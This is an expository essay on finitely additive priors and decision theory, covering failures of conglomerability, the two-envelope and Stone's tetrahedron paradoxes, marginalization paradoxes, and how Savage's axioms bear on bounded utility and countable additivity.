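The random choices in these theorems can be hard to carry out. In one example, a forecaster is penalized for being on the wrong side of 1/2, and some of the admissible rules require a random number that is certain to be above 1/2 and also certain to be within any given distance of it. No countably additive distribution can produce such a number.

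The theorems also don't guarantee that every prior has an optimal rule. Schervish and colleagues give a counterexample with intervals, and a simpler one on the positive integers works similarly. Someone chooses a number m and loses 1/m, plus 1 more if the unknown integer is at most m. Under a diffuse prior, the integer exceeds any given m with probability 1, so the expected loss is 1/m and a larger m is always better. Choosing m at random from a diffuse distribution doesn't help, because m would then exceed each integer with probability 1, and the expected loss would be 1 whatever the unknown integer is.

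If we count utility as negative loss, a lower limit on losses is an upper limit on utility. The theorems therefore cover someone who thinks outcomes can be arbitrarily bad but not arbitrarily good, and exclude someone who thinks saving more lives is always proportionally better. If that second person can choose any whole number m and save m lives, every choice is worse than the next one in every state, so no choice is admissible, and no prior makes any choice optimal.

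## What happens when someone with such a prior learns something?

Before the walker looked at the sky, the value of leaving the umbrella at home was the average of the values it could have after the look, weighted by their probabilities. De Finetti pointed out around 1930 that this relationship between present and future values can fail when a prior is only finitely additive.

A *partition* is a set of possible answers to a question, exactly one of which is true. A prior is *conglomerable* over a partition if the expected value of every gamble lies within the range of its expected values given each answer. For events, as *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) explains, this means that if an event's probability would be between a and b given any of the answers, it must already be between a and b. A prior is *disintegrable* over a partition if the expected value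 of every gamble is the weighted average of its expected values given each answer, as it was for the walker. Every finitely additive probability has both properties when there are finitely many answers, but it may have neither when there are infinitely many.

### Two random integers

Suppose someone draws two positive integers independently, each with a diffuse prior, so that every integer has probability 0. We learn that the first number is 7. The second number is larger unless it is 7 or less, which has probability 0, so it is larger with probability 1. The same would be true if the first number were 7 trillion. But if we look at the second number instead, we conclude that the first is larger with probability 1.

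Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1984), in *The Extent of Non-Conglomerability of Finitely Additive Probabilities*, attribute this example to Paul Lévy. Conglomerability over the first number requires a prior probability of 1 that the second is larger, but conglomerability over the second requires a prior probability of 0. No prior can satisfy both requirements, and the probability that symmetry suggests, 1/2, satisfies neither.

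Even if the two numbers are independent, the probability that the second is larger can be anything from 0 to 1. Independence fixes the probability that the first number is in a set A and the second is in a set B, for any A and B. But if every number in B is larger than every number in A, then A must be finite, so this probability is 0. The same is true if every number in A is larger than every number in B, since B must then be finite.

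We could pick a value by treating the second number as drawn first and averaging over it, which makes the first number larger with probability 1. Prikry and Sudderth (1980) show that when both priors are diffuse, a joint prior built in this order differs as much as possible from every joint prior that is disintegrable over the first number. For any such pair of joint priors, some events have probability as close to 1 as we like under one and as close to 0 under the other.

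A defender of diffuse priors could object to the conditional probabilities in this example, because the event that the first number is 7 has probability 0 and Bayes' rule does not apply to it. But in other examples, every possible answer has positive probability.

### Paying not to know

Someone has a uniform prior over the integers, so she gives probability 0.999 to the integer's not being a multiple of 1,000. We sort the integers into groups. The multiples of 1,000 go into infinitely many groups according to how often 2 divides them. Then we list all the other integers (1, −1, 2, −2, and so on) and add one to each group:

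| group | multiples of 1,000 in the group | other integer in the group | probability of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times an odd number | 1 | 1/2,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 times an odd number | −1 | 1/4,000 |
| 3 | 4,000 times an odd number | 2 | 1/8,000 |
| … | … | … | … |

Every integer belongs to exactly one group (we can put 0 in the first). She then learns which group contains the integer. Each group has positive probability, so she can use Bayes' rule. The one integer in the group that isn't a multiple of 1,000 has probability 0, so her probability that the integer is a multiple of 1,000 rises from 0.001 to 1, whichever group it is in.

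Suppose she can win 1 unit by guessing correctly whether the integer is a multiple of 1,000. If she guesses now, she will say that it isn't, and she expects to win with probability 0.999. She knows that if she hears the group first, she will say that it is, whichever group she hears. She currently gives that guess a probability of 0.001 of winning, so she should pay up to 0.998 units to avoid hearing the group before she guesses. She could instead promise to ignore the group, but once she has heard it, she will expect to lose by keeping her promise and will pay to get out of it.

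She can also lose money for certain. She buys a ticket for 0.99 units that pays 1 if the integer is not a multiple of 1,000. After hearing the group, she thinks the ticket is worthless and sells it for 0.01, so she loses 0.98 units whatever the integer is. *Finite Additivity, Complete Additivity, and the Comparative Principle* (Seidenfeld, Kadane and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for turning such failures into a sure loss, with one bet for each possible answer. Lin also had reason to avoid free information, but only because her ticket to the St. Petersburg gamble had infinite expected value, whereas no payoff here is larger than 1.

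Whoever chooses the question can control what someone with this prior concludes. Suppose we divide the even integers into infinitely many groups of positive probability, add one odd integer to each, and tell her which group contains the unknown integer. Whichever group it is, she will become certain that the integer is even. If we divide the odd integers instead and add one even integer to each group, she will become certain that it is odd. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld called this "reasoning to a foregone conclusion" in 1996.

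### Which priors fail

This can't happen with a countably additive prior. If the possible answers are h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, countable additivity gives

P(E) = P(h₁) · P(E given h₁) + P(h₂) · P(E given h₂) + …

The weights P(h₁), P(h₂), … add up to 1, so P(E) is an average of the conditional probabilities and lies within their range. But in the example with the groups, they add up to only 0.001. Pruss (2012) writes that he came to see the need for countable additivity when he learned about failures of conglomerability, which he calls pathological.

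Schervish and colleagues proved in 1984 that every prior that is finitely but not countably additive has failures of this kind. Their proof uses the fact that every finitely additive probability is a mixture of a countably additive part and a *purely* finitely additive part, which has no countably additive component. Let β be the weight of the purely finitely additive part. Over a countable partition, an event's probability can't be more than β above all its conditional probabilities, or more than β below all of them, but failures of every size below β occur. If the prior takes infinitely many values and covers enough events, there is such a failure in which every answer has positive probability.

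*On the Equivalence of Conglomerability and Disintegrability for Unbounded Random Variables* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2009) gives an example due to Lester Dubins in which β is 1/2. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she draws a positive integer that is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4 and so on. If it lands tails, she draws one from a diffuse prior. Every positive integer has positive probability, but only because the coin might land heads. Anyone who learns the integer, whatever it is, will therefore be certain that the coin landed heads, although the probability of heads was 1/2.

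A uniform prior is purely finitely additive, so β is 1. If we use a million instead of 1,000, her probability that the integer is a multiple of it rises from 0.000001 to 1.

Some purely finitely additive priors take only finitely many values. For instance, a prior based on a free ultrafilter can give every set a probability of 0 or 1, so it can't give positive probability to infinitely many separate answers. For these priors, Schervish and colleagues need conditional probabilities given events of probability 0. They assume that these conditional probabilities are consistent with one another, and again find failures of size almost β. Bruce Hill and David Lane published another proof of the link between conglomerability and countable additivity in 1985.

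A finitely additive prior can still be conglomerable over particular infinite partitions. Schervish and colleagues show that some purely finitely additive priors can be made conglomerable over any finite number of partitions chosen in advance. But if two people's priors are both conglomerable over the same partition, their average may not be.

These theorems are about events. Dubins (1975), in *Finitely Additive Conditional Probabilities, Conglomerability and Disintegrations*, proved that a prior is conglomerable over a partition for all bounded gambles if and only if it is disintegrable over that partition. So if someone with bounded utility keeps the value of every gamble within the range of its future values, each gamble's value is also the average of its future values, as she would want for planning.

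### Two envelopes

One envelope contains 2ⁿ units of utility and another contains 2ⁿ⁺¹, where n has a uniform prior over the integers. Someone picks an envelope by tossing a fair coin, opens it and finds 8 units. The other envelope contains 16 if n is 3, and 4 if n is 2. If she gives these two integers equal weight, the other envelope has an expected value of 1/2 × 16 + 1/2 × 4 = 10 units, which is 1.25 times what she has. The same calculation works for every amount, so she should swap no matter what she finds. It seems, then, that she should swap without looking. But if she had picked the other envelope, the same reasoning would apply, and she should have swapped it for the one she has now.

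It is natural to blame the prior. Every amount has probability 0, so the probabilities of 1/2 come from the equal weights and not from Bayes' rule. But the philosopher John Broome showed in 1995 that the puzzle also arises with a proper prior. In his version, n is 0 or more and

P(n) = 2ⁿ / 3ⁿ⁺¹.

These probabilities are 1/3, 2/9, 4/27, 8/81 and so on, and add up to 1. If she finds 8 units, n is either 2, which has probability 12/81, or 3, which has probability 8/81. The other envelope therefore contains 4 with probability 3/5 and 16 with probability 2/5. Its expected value is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 16 = 8.8 units, or 1.1 times what she has. This factor is the same for every amount above the smallest. If she finds 1 unit, the other envelope must contain 2.

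So the advice to swap depends on infinite expectations, not on a diffuse prior. Under Broome's prior, the smaller amount has an expected value of 1/3 × (1 + 4/3 + 16/9 + …), which is infinite. If it were finite, both envelopes would have the same finite expected value, because the coin is equally likely to put the smaller amount in either one. The average gain from swapping would then be 0, so she couldn't expect a gain for every amount she might find.

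If her utility is bounded, swapping cannot be better at every amount. Suppose no amount above 1,024 is worth more to her than 1,024. If she finds 1,024 units under Broome's prior, swapping is worth only 0.6 × 512 + 0.4 × 1,024 = 716.8, so she should keep what she has. In the version with equal weights, swapping at 1,024 loses 256 units on average. Swapping at 512, 256, 128 and so on gains 128, 64, 32 and so on, and these gains add up to exactly the 256 lost at 1,024. No other bounded utility function would justify swapping at every amount. With equal weights, each doubling would have to add more utility than the one before, so utility would have no limit.

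A diffuse prior produces a different puzzle, even when utility is bounded. We put two independent random integers in the envelopes and give 1 unit to whoever ends up with the larger one. Whatever number someone with this prior finds in her envelope, she is certain that the other is larger, so she wants to swap. A proper prior can't make her want to swap whatever she finds, because if her number is large enough, the other is probably smaller.

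In Broome's version, her expected gain from swapping is at least 0.2 units given any amount in her own envelope. By symmetry, her expected loss is at least 0.2 units given any amount in the other envelope. The overall expected gain is undefined because it has the form ∞ − ∞. Someone who follows de Finetti could still put a price on the swap, but no price is both at least 0.2 and at most −0.2. If the price is 0.2 or more, conglomerability fails over the contents of the other envelope, and if it is less than 0.2, conglomerability fails over the contents of her own. The structure is the same as in the two-integers example, but here the prior is countably additive.

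### Gambles with boosted prices

Conglomerability can also fail under a countably additive probability when all prices are finite, if they include a boost above the expected value. The 2009 paper by Schervish and colleagues gives an example that amounts to tossing a fair coin until it has landed heads twice. The total number of tosses, k, has an expected value of 4. Given k, the first head is equally likely to have come on any of the first k − 1 tosses.

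The gamble *Early* pays k units if the first head came before toss k/2, and nothing otherwise. *Late* pays k units if the first head came after that point, and nothing otherwise. For any given k, the two gambles have the same expected value. But a person can coherently set a price of 14 on a gamble that always pays k units and attach the whole boost of 10 to *Early*, so she will pay 10 units more for *Early* than for *Late*. Once she learns k, whatever it is, she no longer prefers *Early*, so her prices are not disintegrable over k.

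They are still conglomerable for a large collection of gambles that includes all bounded ones as well as *Early* and *Late*. When k is odd, the expected value of *Early* given k is k/2, which grows without limit, so even a price 10 units too high lies within the range of the conditional values. Dubins's equivalence therefore fails for some collections of unbounded gambles.

It holds again if, for every gamble in the collection, we also include the gamble minus its conditional expected value. (The original gambles and all their conditional values must have finite prices.) For example, the gamble that pays *Early* minus *Late* has value 0 given any k but a price of 10, so including it reveals the failure. Even with unbounded gambles, disintegrability implies conglomerability as long as the values are finite. A person with unbounded utility who wants to plan ahead should therefore check the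 averages, since it isn't enough for prices to fall within the right range.

### Stone's tetrahedron

Statisticians who use improper priors ran into the same kind of conflict. In *Strong Inconsistency from Uniform Priors* (1976), Mervyn Stone described a tetrahedral die whose faces carry two pairs of opposite symbols, which we can call N and S, and E and W. Someone rolls the die many times and writes the results in a row, erasing any two opposite symbols that end up next to each other. She then rolls once more, applies the same rule, and shows us the final string. We want to find the probability that the last roll caused an erasure.

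If we knew the string before the last roll, the answer would be easy. Unless that string was empty, exactly one of the four faces would erase its last symbol, so the probability is 1/4. (If it was empty, the probability is 0.)

Suppose we see only the final string, NNE, and our prior gives every possible earlier string the same weight. The earlier string may have been NN, followed by a roll of E. Otherwise it was NNEN, NNES or NNEE, and the last roll erased a symbol. Each of these four strings had a 1/4 probability of turning into NNE, so they are equally probable, and the posterior probability of an erasure is 3/4. The same is true for every other final string except the empty one, which makes an erasure certain.

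Anyone who trusts this posterior will pay 0.70 units for a ticket that pays 1 if there was an erasure. But the ticket pays at most 0.25 on average, whatever the earlier string was. Stone called this *strong inconsistency*. As with the two integers, no single probability of an erasure lies in both the range given the earlier string and the range given the final string.

We can see what has gone wrong by using a proper prior. Suppose that all strings of up to 1,000 symbols are equally probable. Each additional symbol triples the number of possible strings, so about two thirds of them have exactly 1,000 symbols. About two thirds of the time, the final string has 1,000 or 1,001 symbols, and we can be certain that there was no erasure, since the earlier string would have had more than 1,000 symbols. In the remaining third of cases, the posterior probability of an erasure is 3/4. The average is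 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, which matches the prior probability of an erasure. A limit of a million symbols gives the same fractions. For any given final string, the posteriors converge to those of the improper prior as the limit rises, but however high the limit is, someone with the proper prior expects the two posteriors to agree only about a third of the time.

Not every improper prior has this problem. For example, we could give every length the same total weight and divide it equally among the strings of that length. A string with two more symbols then has a ninth of the weight. For all but the shortest final strings, the three longer candidates together have a third of the weight of the shorter one, so the posterior probability of an erasure is 1/4. Stone's example is therefore an argument against giving all strings equal weight, and it shows that the weights in an improper prior need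 checking.

### The marginalization paradox

In 1973, Philip Dawid, Stone and James Zidek described a related family of conflicts, now known as marginalization paradoxes. Lindqvist and Taraldsen work through an early example from Stone and Dawid. We can picture it as two lamps with independent, exponentially distributed lifetimes x and y. The first lamp fails at rate θφ and the second at rate φ. We want to know θ, the ratio of the two rates. Suppose θ is either 1 or 3, with equal prior probability, and φ has an improper prior that gives equal weight to all positive rates.

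One analyst sees both lifetimes. After averaging over φ, she finds that the posterior weight of θ is proportional to

θ / (θ + z)³, where z = y/x.

Her conclusion depends on the lifetimes only through their ratio z. A second analyst learns only z. Its probability density is θ/(θ + z)², whatever the value of φ, so he uses that as the weight of θ. If both lamps last equally long, z is 1. The first analyst then gives θ = 1 a probability of 8/11, or about 0.73, and the second gives it 4/7, or about 0.57. They disagree even though both used only the ratio of the lifetimes.

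Lindqvist and Taraldsen accept the first analyst's posterior given both lifetimes, but reject the second's. The improper prior gives infinite weight to every range of values for z, so in their theory we can't condition on z alone. For the same reason, we can't infer the posterior given z from the fact that x makes no difference once z is known.

If φ has weight 1/φ instead, both formulas give 4/7. Stone and Dawid attributed this agreement to the choice of 1/φ, the common prior for a scale parameter. Lindqvist and Taraldsen think it is more like a coincidence, because z still has infinite weight in every range.

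Their calculation with a proper prior helps explain the disagreement. Suppose φ is uniform between 0 and 500. The second analyst is now right that the ratio alone gives 4/7, but the first analyst's probability also depends on x. Her probability for θ = 1 is 0.73 if both lamps last 1 hour, but only about 0.40 if both last 0.001 hours. Her probabilities average 4/7 over all the lifetimes that could have produced the same ratio. Raising the upper limit on φ makes the lifetimes that give low probabilities shorter but no rarer, whereas the improper prior leaves them out altogether.

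Schervish and colleagues interpret such paradoxes as failures of disintegrability. A uniform improper prior corresponds to a finitely additive prior that gives probability 0 to every interval of finite length, and this prior may not be disintegrable over the data. On this interpretation, both analysts can be right, and the mistake is to assume that if every value of x leads to 0.73, the probability given z alone must be 0.73.

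The problem can also arise without an improper prior. Hill's rule *A₍ₙ₎* predicts the next measurement without a model of how the measurements arise. After n measurements, it gives the next one an equal chance of falling into each of the n + 1 intervals below, between and above them. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) lists it among the finitely additive rules that can fail conglomerability, and treats conglomerability as a minimum requirement for learning from successive observations.

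### Do countably additive priors fail too?

Suppose a meteorite is equally likely to land anywhere on a perfectly round Earth. The band within 30° of the equator makes up half the surface, so the meteorite lands there with probability 1/2. Now suppose we learn which circle through the poles it landed on. If we treat all points on that circle alike, the probability is 1/3, because a third of the circle lies within 30° of the equator. The same is true for every circle through the poles, so the prior probability of 1/2 is outside the range of the conditional probabilities, even though the prior is countably additive.

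This example is a version of the *Borel paradox*, and its partition has uncountably many possible answers. *Nonconglomerability for Countably Additive Measures That Are Not κ-Additive* (2016) shows more generally, using de Finetti's and Dubins's theory of conditional probability, that under some technical assumptions, any prior that violates the additivity rule for some uncountable number of events fails conglomerability over a partition of at most that size.

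Seidenfeld and colleagues use this result to defend finite additivity. Someone who requires conglomerability over every partition has to accept *complete additivity*, the rule that any union of events with probability 0 has probability 0, however many there are. This would rule out a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, where each number has probability 0 but the whole interval has probability 1. Few people would give up such distributions, so Seidenfeld and colleagues ask why conglomerability should be required only for countable partitions.

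One answer is to use Kolmogorov's theory of conditional probability, which requires conditional probabilities to average to the unconditional ones. On each circle through the poles, points near the equator get more weight because neighbouring circles are farther apart there, and the probability is 1/2 again. But we could describe the same circle as the equator for a different pair of poles and ask for the meteorite's latitude relative to them. The theory then makes all points on the circle equally likely. The probability given a circle therefore depends on which question we asked about the meteorite's location. Seidenfeld and colleagues add that Kolmogorov's approach applies only to countably additive probabilities, so it can't be a neutral argument for countable additivity, and that the required conditional probabilities don't always exist.

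This is a good reply to anyone who demands conglomerability over every partition, but it doesn't help the person who became certain that her integer was a multiple of 1,000. Every group had positive probability, so Bayes' rule determined her conditional probabilities, and Dubins's and Kolmogorov's theories give the same values for them. No countably additive prior can fail in this way. Someone can limit the requirement to partitions in which every group has positive probability. It then still excludes every uniform prior over the integers and permits the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. This restriction isn't arbitrary, because these are the cases in which the prior alone determines what to believe after the evidence.

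Howson (2014), in *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation*, keeps finite additivity and gives up conditionalisation, which is updating by Bayes' rule. But if the person learns that her integer is in the second group and still gives probability 0.999 to its not being a multiple of 1,000, she must be 99.9% sure that it is −1, the only integer in the group that isn't a multiple of 1,000. Before, she gave −1 probability 0. If she rejects both this conclusion and Bayes' rule, her prior no longer determines her new probabilities, and she needs another way to choose them.

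De Finetti did not require conglomerability, and neither did Peter Williams, who extended his theory of conditional prices, although Peter Walley's later theory does. *Williams Coherence and Beyond* (2015) holds that we shouldn't rule out failures of conglomerability in advance. A defender of this view can point out that the first N groups together have a probability of less than 0.001, however large N is, so with probability at least 0.999 the number of the group has more digits than the person with the groups could read in her lifetime. Suppose instead that she hears the group's number only if it is at most a million, and otherwise hears that it is larger. There are then finitely many possible answers, so conglomerability holds. She is more than 99.8% sure that she will hear that the number is larger, and if she does, her probability that the integer is not a multiple of 1,000 rises from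 0.999 to almost 1.

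## What do axioms for rational preference say about boundedness and additivity?

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage derived a prior from preferences instead of starting with one. He listed axioms for a rational person's preferences among acts, and proved that anyone who satisfies them chooses as if she had a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome, and maximized expected utility. The probability must be finitely additive but need not be countably additive. The axioms also force utility to be bounded, which Savage hadn't intended.

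The forum essay *a summary of savages foundations for probability* explains that Savage's derivation is attractive because it starts only with preferences. Cox's theorem, another well-known argument for using probabilities, assumes that the plausibility of a statement is a real number. Arguments from sure losses seem to assume that the bettor already maximizes some kind of expected utility.

### From preferences to probabilities

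Savage treats every set of states as an event, and every way of assigning outcomes to states as an act. His seven axioms are roughly these:

- *P1 (ordering)*: She can compare any two acts, and her preferences are transitive.
- *P2 (sure-thing principle)*: If two acts have the same outcomes outside some event, her preference between them doesn't depend on what those shared outcomes are.
- *P3*: Replacing one outcome with a better one throughout an event improves an act, unless she treats the event as impossible.
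- *P4*: If she would rather bet on A than on B for one prize, she would also rather bet on A for any other prize.
- *P5*: She isn't indifferent between all outcomes.
- *P6 (fineness)*: Suppose f is better than g, and x is any outcome. She can divide the states into finitely many events such that f stays better than g even if one of the two acts gives x throughout any one of these events.
- *P7*: If f is at least as good as each outcome that g could have, then f is at least as good as g. The same holds with "at most" instead of "at least", and when she considers only the states in some event.

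*Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) states the theorem that preferences satisfy all seven axioms if and only if they maximize the expectation of a bounded utility function under a unique finitely additive probability. This probability must also let us divide events as finely as we like.

We can infer an agent's probabilities from her bets. She considers event A more probable than event B if she would rather win a prize when A happens than win the same prize when B happens. Suppose the states are the integers and she considers all ten remainders on division by 10 equally probable. If she would rather bet that the integer's first digit is 1 than that its remainder is 0 or 1, but would rather bet on a remainder from 0 to 3 than on a first digit of 1, then her probability for a first digit of 1 is between 0.2 and 0.4. If she also considers all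 remainders on division by 1,000 equally probable, similar comparisons locate that probability to within a few thousandths.

We can then find her utilities from *simple acts*, which have only finitely many outcomes. If she is indifferent between outcome y and an act that gives z with probability 0.7 and x otherwise, we can assign x, y and z utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1.

Without P6, her comparisons might not determine her probabilities. *Clarification of some mathematical misunderstandings about Savage's foundations of statistics, 1954* (Wakker, 1993) gives an example that also works for the integers. We mix a uniform prior, with weight 1/3, and a prior w, with weight 2/3. The prior w gives every set a probability of 0 or 1, and gives 0 to every set to which the uniform prior gives 0. If w gives 1 to one event and 0 to another, the first is more probable under the mixture. The uniform prior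 matters only when w gives both events the same value. Weights of 1/4 and 3/4 lead to the same comparisons, so we can't tell from her bets which mixture she has. P6 excludes both mixtures, because however she divides the integers into finitely many events, w gives probability 1 to one of them.

### Why countable additivity doesn't follow

The sure-thing principle implies that adding an event C to both A and B doesn't change which is more probable, as long as C overlaps with neither. We can repeat this any finite number of times, but none of the axioms covers the union of infinitely many events.

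A uniform prior over the integers shows that all seven axioms together don't imply countable additivity either. Someone with this prior who gives every outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and maximizes expected utility satisfies P1 to P5. For P6, suppose that f is worth 0.01 more to her than g. She can sort the integers by their remainders on division by 1,000. Changing either act on one of these thousand sets changes its value by at most 0.001, so she still prefers f. She satisfies P7 because the average of g's utilities can't exceed an upper bound on them.

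When the states are the integers, the axioms exclude every countably additive prior. If someone gave the integer 7 a positive probability, she would prefer a bet on 7 to no bet at all. By P6, she could then divide the integers into finitely many events such that a bet on 7 is better than a bet on any one of them. But one of these events contains 7, so a bet on it is at least as good as a bet on 7. The same argument applies to every integer, so each must have probability 0, and under countable additivity the probabilities would then sum to 0 instead of 1. Someone who gives the positive integers probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on can satisfy the axioms only if we add more detail to the states, such as where a spinning pointer stops.

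Savage wasn't troubled by the lack of countable additivity. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), he knew of no argument for requiring it and thought many people find uniform distributions over the integers natural. Kolmogorov himself thought it almost impossible to explain the axiom's empirical meaning. *On rereading Savage* doubts that finite additivity helps, because a uniform distribution would still have to be over finitely many integers. This is mistaken, since the person above has a uniform prior over all the integers and satisfies all of Savage's axioms.

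### Why utility has to be bounded

Wakker recounts that Savage and Peter Fishburn discovered the bound on utility only after the book's first edition. We can derive it by contradiction, supposing that utility has no upper limit. P6 guarantees separate events with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which we can picture as the possible lengths of the St. Petersburg game. Let f be the act that pays 2ⁿ units if the game lasts n tosses, and let f⁺ be the same except that it pays 3 units instead of 2 if the game lasts one toss.

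Under P7, f is better than every outcome, however good. A simple act that pays the same as f if the game ends within k tosses, and 2 units if it lasts longer, is worth more than k units. In the longer games f always pays at least 2 units, so by P7 and the sure-thing principle f is at least as good as the simple act. So f is worth more than k units, for any k.

Every possible outcome of f⁺ has a finite utility, so f is better than each of them. P7 then implies that f is at least as good as f⁺. But f⁺ pays more than f on an event with probability 1/2 and the same everywhere else, so P2 and P3 imply that f⁺ is strictly better than f. These two conclusions contradict each other, so utility must have an upper limit. The same argument with losses shows that it must also have a lower limit.

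Like Christiano's proof about lotteries, this argument uses only comparisons of better and worse for the infinite gambles. It also doesn't use countable additivity, so adopting a merely finitely additive prior doesn't remove the bound.

### Keeping utility unbounded

The contradiction disappears if the axioms apply only to simple acts, but then they provide no values for gambles with infinitely many payoffs. Fishburn's *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975) gives axioms for preferences among lotteries that may have infinitely many outcomes and need not be countably additive. These axioms are necessary and sufficient for a utility function, possibly unbounded, that gives every lottery under consideration a finite expectation.

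Such axioms must keep very unlikely extreme outcomes from mattering too much. Fishburn used a simpler condition in 1982, which ignores all outcomes beyond some level and considers each lottery conditional on the rest. If one lottery is better than another, it must stay better when the level is extreme enough. Wakker shows that this works only under countable additivity. Suppose a coin toss pays 1 unit on heads and 1/n on tails, where n is a positive integer with a diffuse prior. The gamble is worth 1/2, so 3/4 for certain is better. But if we ignore payoffs below any positive level, however small, only heads is left with positive probability, so the gamble is worth 1 and is better than 3/4.

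Wakker changes the extreme payoffs instead of ignoring them. His condition, *truncation-continuity*, has two parts:

- If f is better than a simple act g, then f is still better than g after we lower all of f's payoffs above some cap to that cap.
- If f is worse than g, then f is still worse than g after we raise all of f's payoffs below some floor to that floor.

For the coin toss, raising every payoff below 0.1 to 0.1 gives a gamble worth 0.55, which is still worse than 3/4.

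We can look for truncation-continuity in a person's choices. The coin gamble that pays 1.5ⁿ units after n tosses has an expected utility of 3, so she should prefer it to 2.9 units for certain. We then ask whether she still prefers it with all payoffs capped at 1.5¹¹, or about 86 units. The capped gamble has an expected utility of about 2.92, so she should say yes. If she says no, she might still say yes to a higher cap, so no finite number of questions can prove that she violates truncation-continuity. Wakker knows of no similarly direct way to translate the conditions in Dunford and Schwartz's definition of the integral into preferences.

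Like the capping rule, truncation-continuity excludes the boosts that de Finetti's theory allowed, because capping a gamble removes its whole boost. It also excludes some gambles with undefined expectations. Suppose the integer n is positive with probability 1/2, and someone considers a payoff of n exactly as good as 0, and therefore better than a loss of 1. If we cap the gains, only the losses are unlimited, so the gamble becomes worse than any fixed loss, including a loss of 1.

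The St. Petersburg gamble satisfies truncation-continuity because it is better than every simple act, and it stays better than any given simple act if its payoffs are capped at a high enough level. Wakker excludes the gamble by assuming that every act under consideration is exactly as good as some simple act.

With these two assumptions, he proves a version of Savage's theorem for unbounded utility. He restricts several axioms to simple acts and adapts P7, but the only one of Savage's axioms he gives up is the requirement that the agent rank all acts. The agent must rank the simple acts and can add any others with finite expected utility, provided she also ranks enough of their capped versions. The probability can still be merely finitely additive, so the theorem covers an agent with a uniform prior over the integers and unbounded utility. She can rank a gamble that pays v(n), the number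 of times 2 divides n, but not one that pays |n|.

Wakker builds up the class of acts in stages, to avoid the apparent circularity of selecting acts by their expected utility when preferences are supposed to come first. An act f with only gains qualifies if some simple act is preferred to every simple act that never pays more than f. Receiving 4 units for certain meets this condition for the gamble that pays 1.5ⁿ, but no simple act meets it for the St. Petersburg gamble.

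Other writers had attributed the bound on utility to P6 and P7. Wakker attributes it to the requirement of a complete ranking, which he considers the most questionable condition in decision theory. His theorem supports his explanation, because it allows unbounded utility once that requirement is dropped. But someone who is offered a St. Petersburg ticket still has to accept or refuse it, and his axioms don't cover that choice.

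### Securing countable additivity

In 1964, C. Villegas found a condition on comparisons of events, *monotone continuity*, that is enough for countable additivity. Suppose that each of the events A₁, A₂, A₃, … includes the one before, and that A is their union. Monotone continuity requires that if no Aₙ is more probable than B, then A is not more probable than B either.

A uniform prior violates this, just as it violates monotone convergence. No set of integers from −k to k is more probable than the multiples of 4, but the union of these sets contains every integer. Kenneth Arrow used Villegas's result to give a countably additive version of Savage's theory. Wakker's theorem for unbounded utility also has a countably additive version, with a similar condition on acts.

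If we require probability to be countably additive, some sets of states may no longer be events. Wakker explains that if every set has to be an event, whether Savage's probability can be countably additive depends on the axioms of set theory. It can't be if we accept the continuum hypothesis, which is that no set is larger than the set of integers but smaller than the set of real numbers. If we reject the hypothesis, such a probability might exist, but nobody could construct it. Villegas and Arrow therefore assign probabilities only to the sets in a *σ-algebra*, a collection that contains the complement of each of its members and the union of any sequence of them. Savage's proof still works for any σ-algebra.

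Stinchcombe (1997), in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities*, points out that restricting the set of acts never limits which outcome an act can have in a single state. If every single state is an event, changing a permitted act's outcome in any one state gives another permitted act. The restriction excludes only some patterns of outcomes across infinitely many states.

Savage preferred to treat every set as an event. He argued that on the interval from 0 to 1, no countably additive probability can give each subinterval a probability equal to its length and also give every set a probability, whereas a finitely additive one can. Liu finds this reason inconclusive. The argument needs an extra assumption, such as the continuum hypothesis or that shifting a set never changes its probability, and it matters only if every set has to be an event. Liu recommends what he calls *conceptual realism*,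 which includes asking what highly idealized mathematics contributes to a theory of actual decisions. Nobody has to bet on a set that nobody can describe, so it is hard to see why a theory of choice needs a probability for every set.

Liu's criticism seems right, but it doesn't show that rational people must have countably additive priors. Savage's reason doesn't apply to the integers, because every proper prior gives a probability to every set of integers. P6 excludes those priors, even if we restrict the events, as long as each single integer remains an event.

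Gaifman and Liu (2017) weaken Savage's requirements on events in a different way, proving in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* that the events need only include complements and finite unions. Savage's own proof needed a σ-algebra, which he thought odd because he didn't require probabilities to add up over infinite sequences of events. For the integers, we could start with the sets of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a given number, form finite unions, and add or remove finitely many integers. Every uniform prior gives these events the same probabilities, so someone who needs no other events doesn't have to choose between uniform priors. These probabilities are all rational, so no event has probability 1/√2. Savage's proof fails here because it needs events of every probability, but Gaifman and Liu's proof still works.

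Gaifman and Liu also weaken another of Savage's assumptions. He required that, for every outcome, there be an act that gives it in all states, even when that makes little sense, as with enjoying a dry walk in states where it rains. For simple acts, Gaifman and Liu need only two such constant acts, one better than the other. Their system covers the decisions people describe in practice, which have finitely many outcomes. It avoids the bound on utility because the proof of the bound needs an act with infinitely many outcomes. But the gamble that pays v(n) also has infinitely many outcomes, so the system can't be used to value it.

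### Better in every state, but not in expectation

P7 guarantees that an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, but not that an act that is strictly better in every state is strictly better overall. For example, a gamble that pays 1/(1 + |n|) when the integer is n always pays more than nothing, but under a diffuse prior over the integers it is worth 0, the same as nothing.

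The same problem arises whenever an event A has positive probability but consists of separate null sets E₁, E₂, E₃, and so on. Suppose act f yields utility c throughout A, while act g yields c + 1 on E₁, c + 1/2 on E₂, c + 1/3 on E₃, and so on, and matches f outside A. For any m, the first m null sets together have probability 0, and on all the others g yields less than 1/m more than f. The difference in expected utility is therefore less than 1/m for every m, so it is 0.

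Wakker (1993), in *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance*, found that such ties occur when the possible utilities include an interval and the probability is, loosely speaking, constructive. In his example, someone who satisfies all of Savage's axioms is willing to exchange an act for one that is certain to have a worse outcome. This can't happen if both acts are simple, because they then have only finitely many pairs of outcomes, so the smallest improvement is greater than 0.

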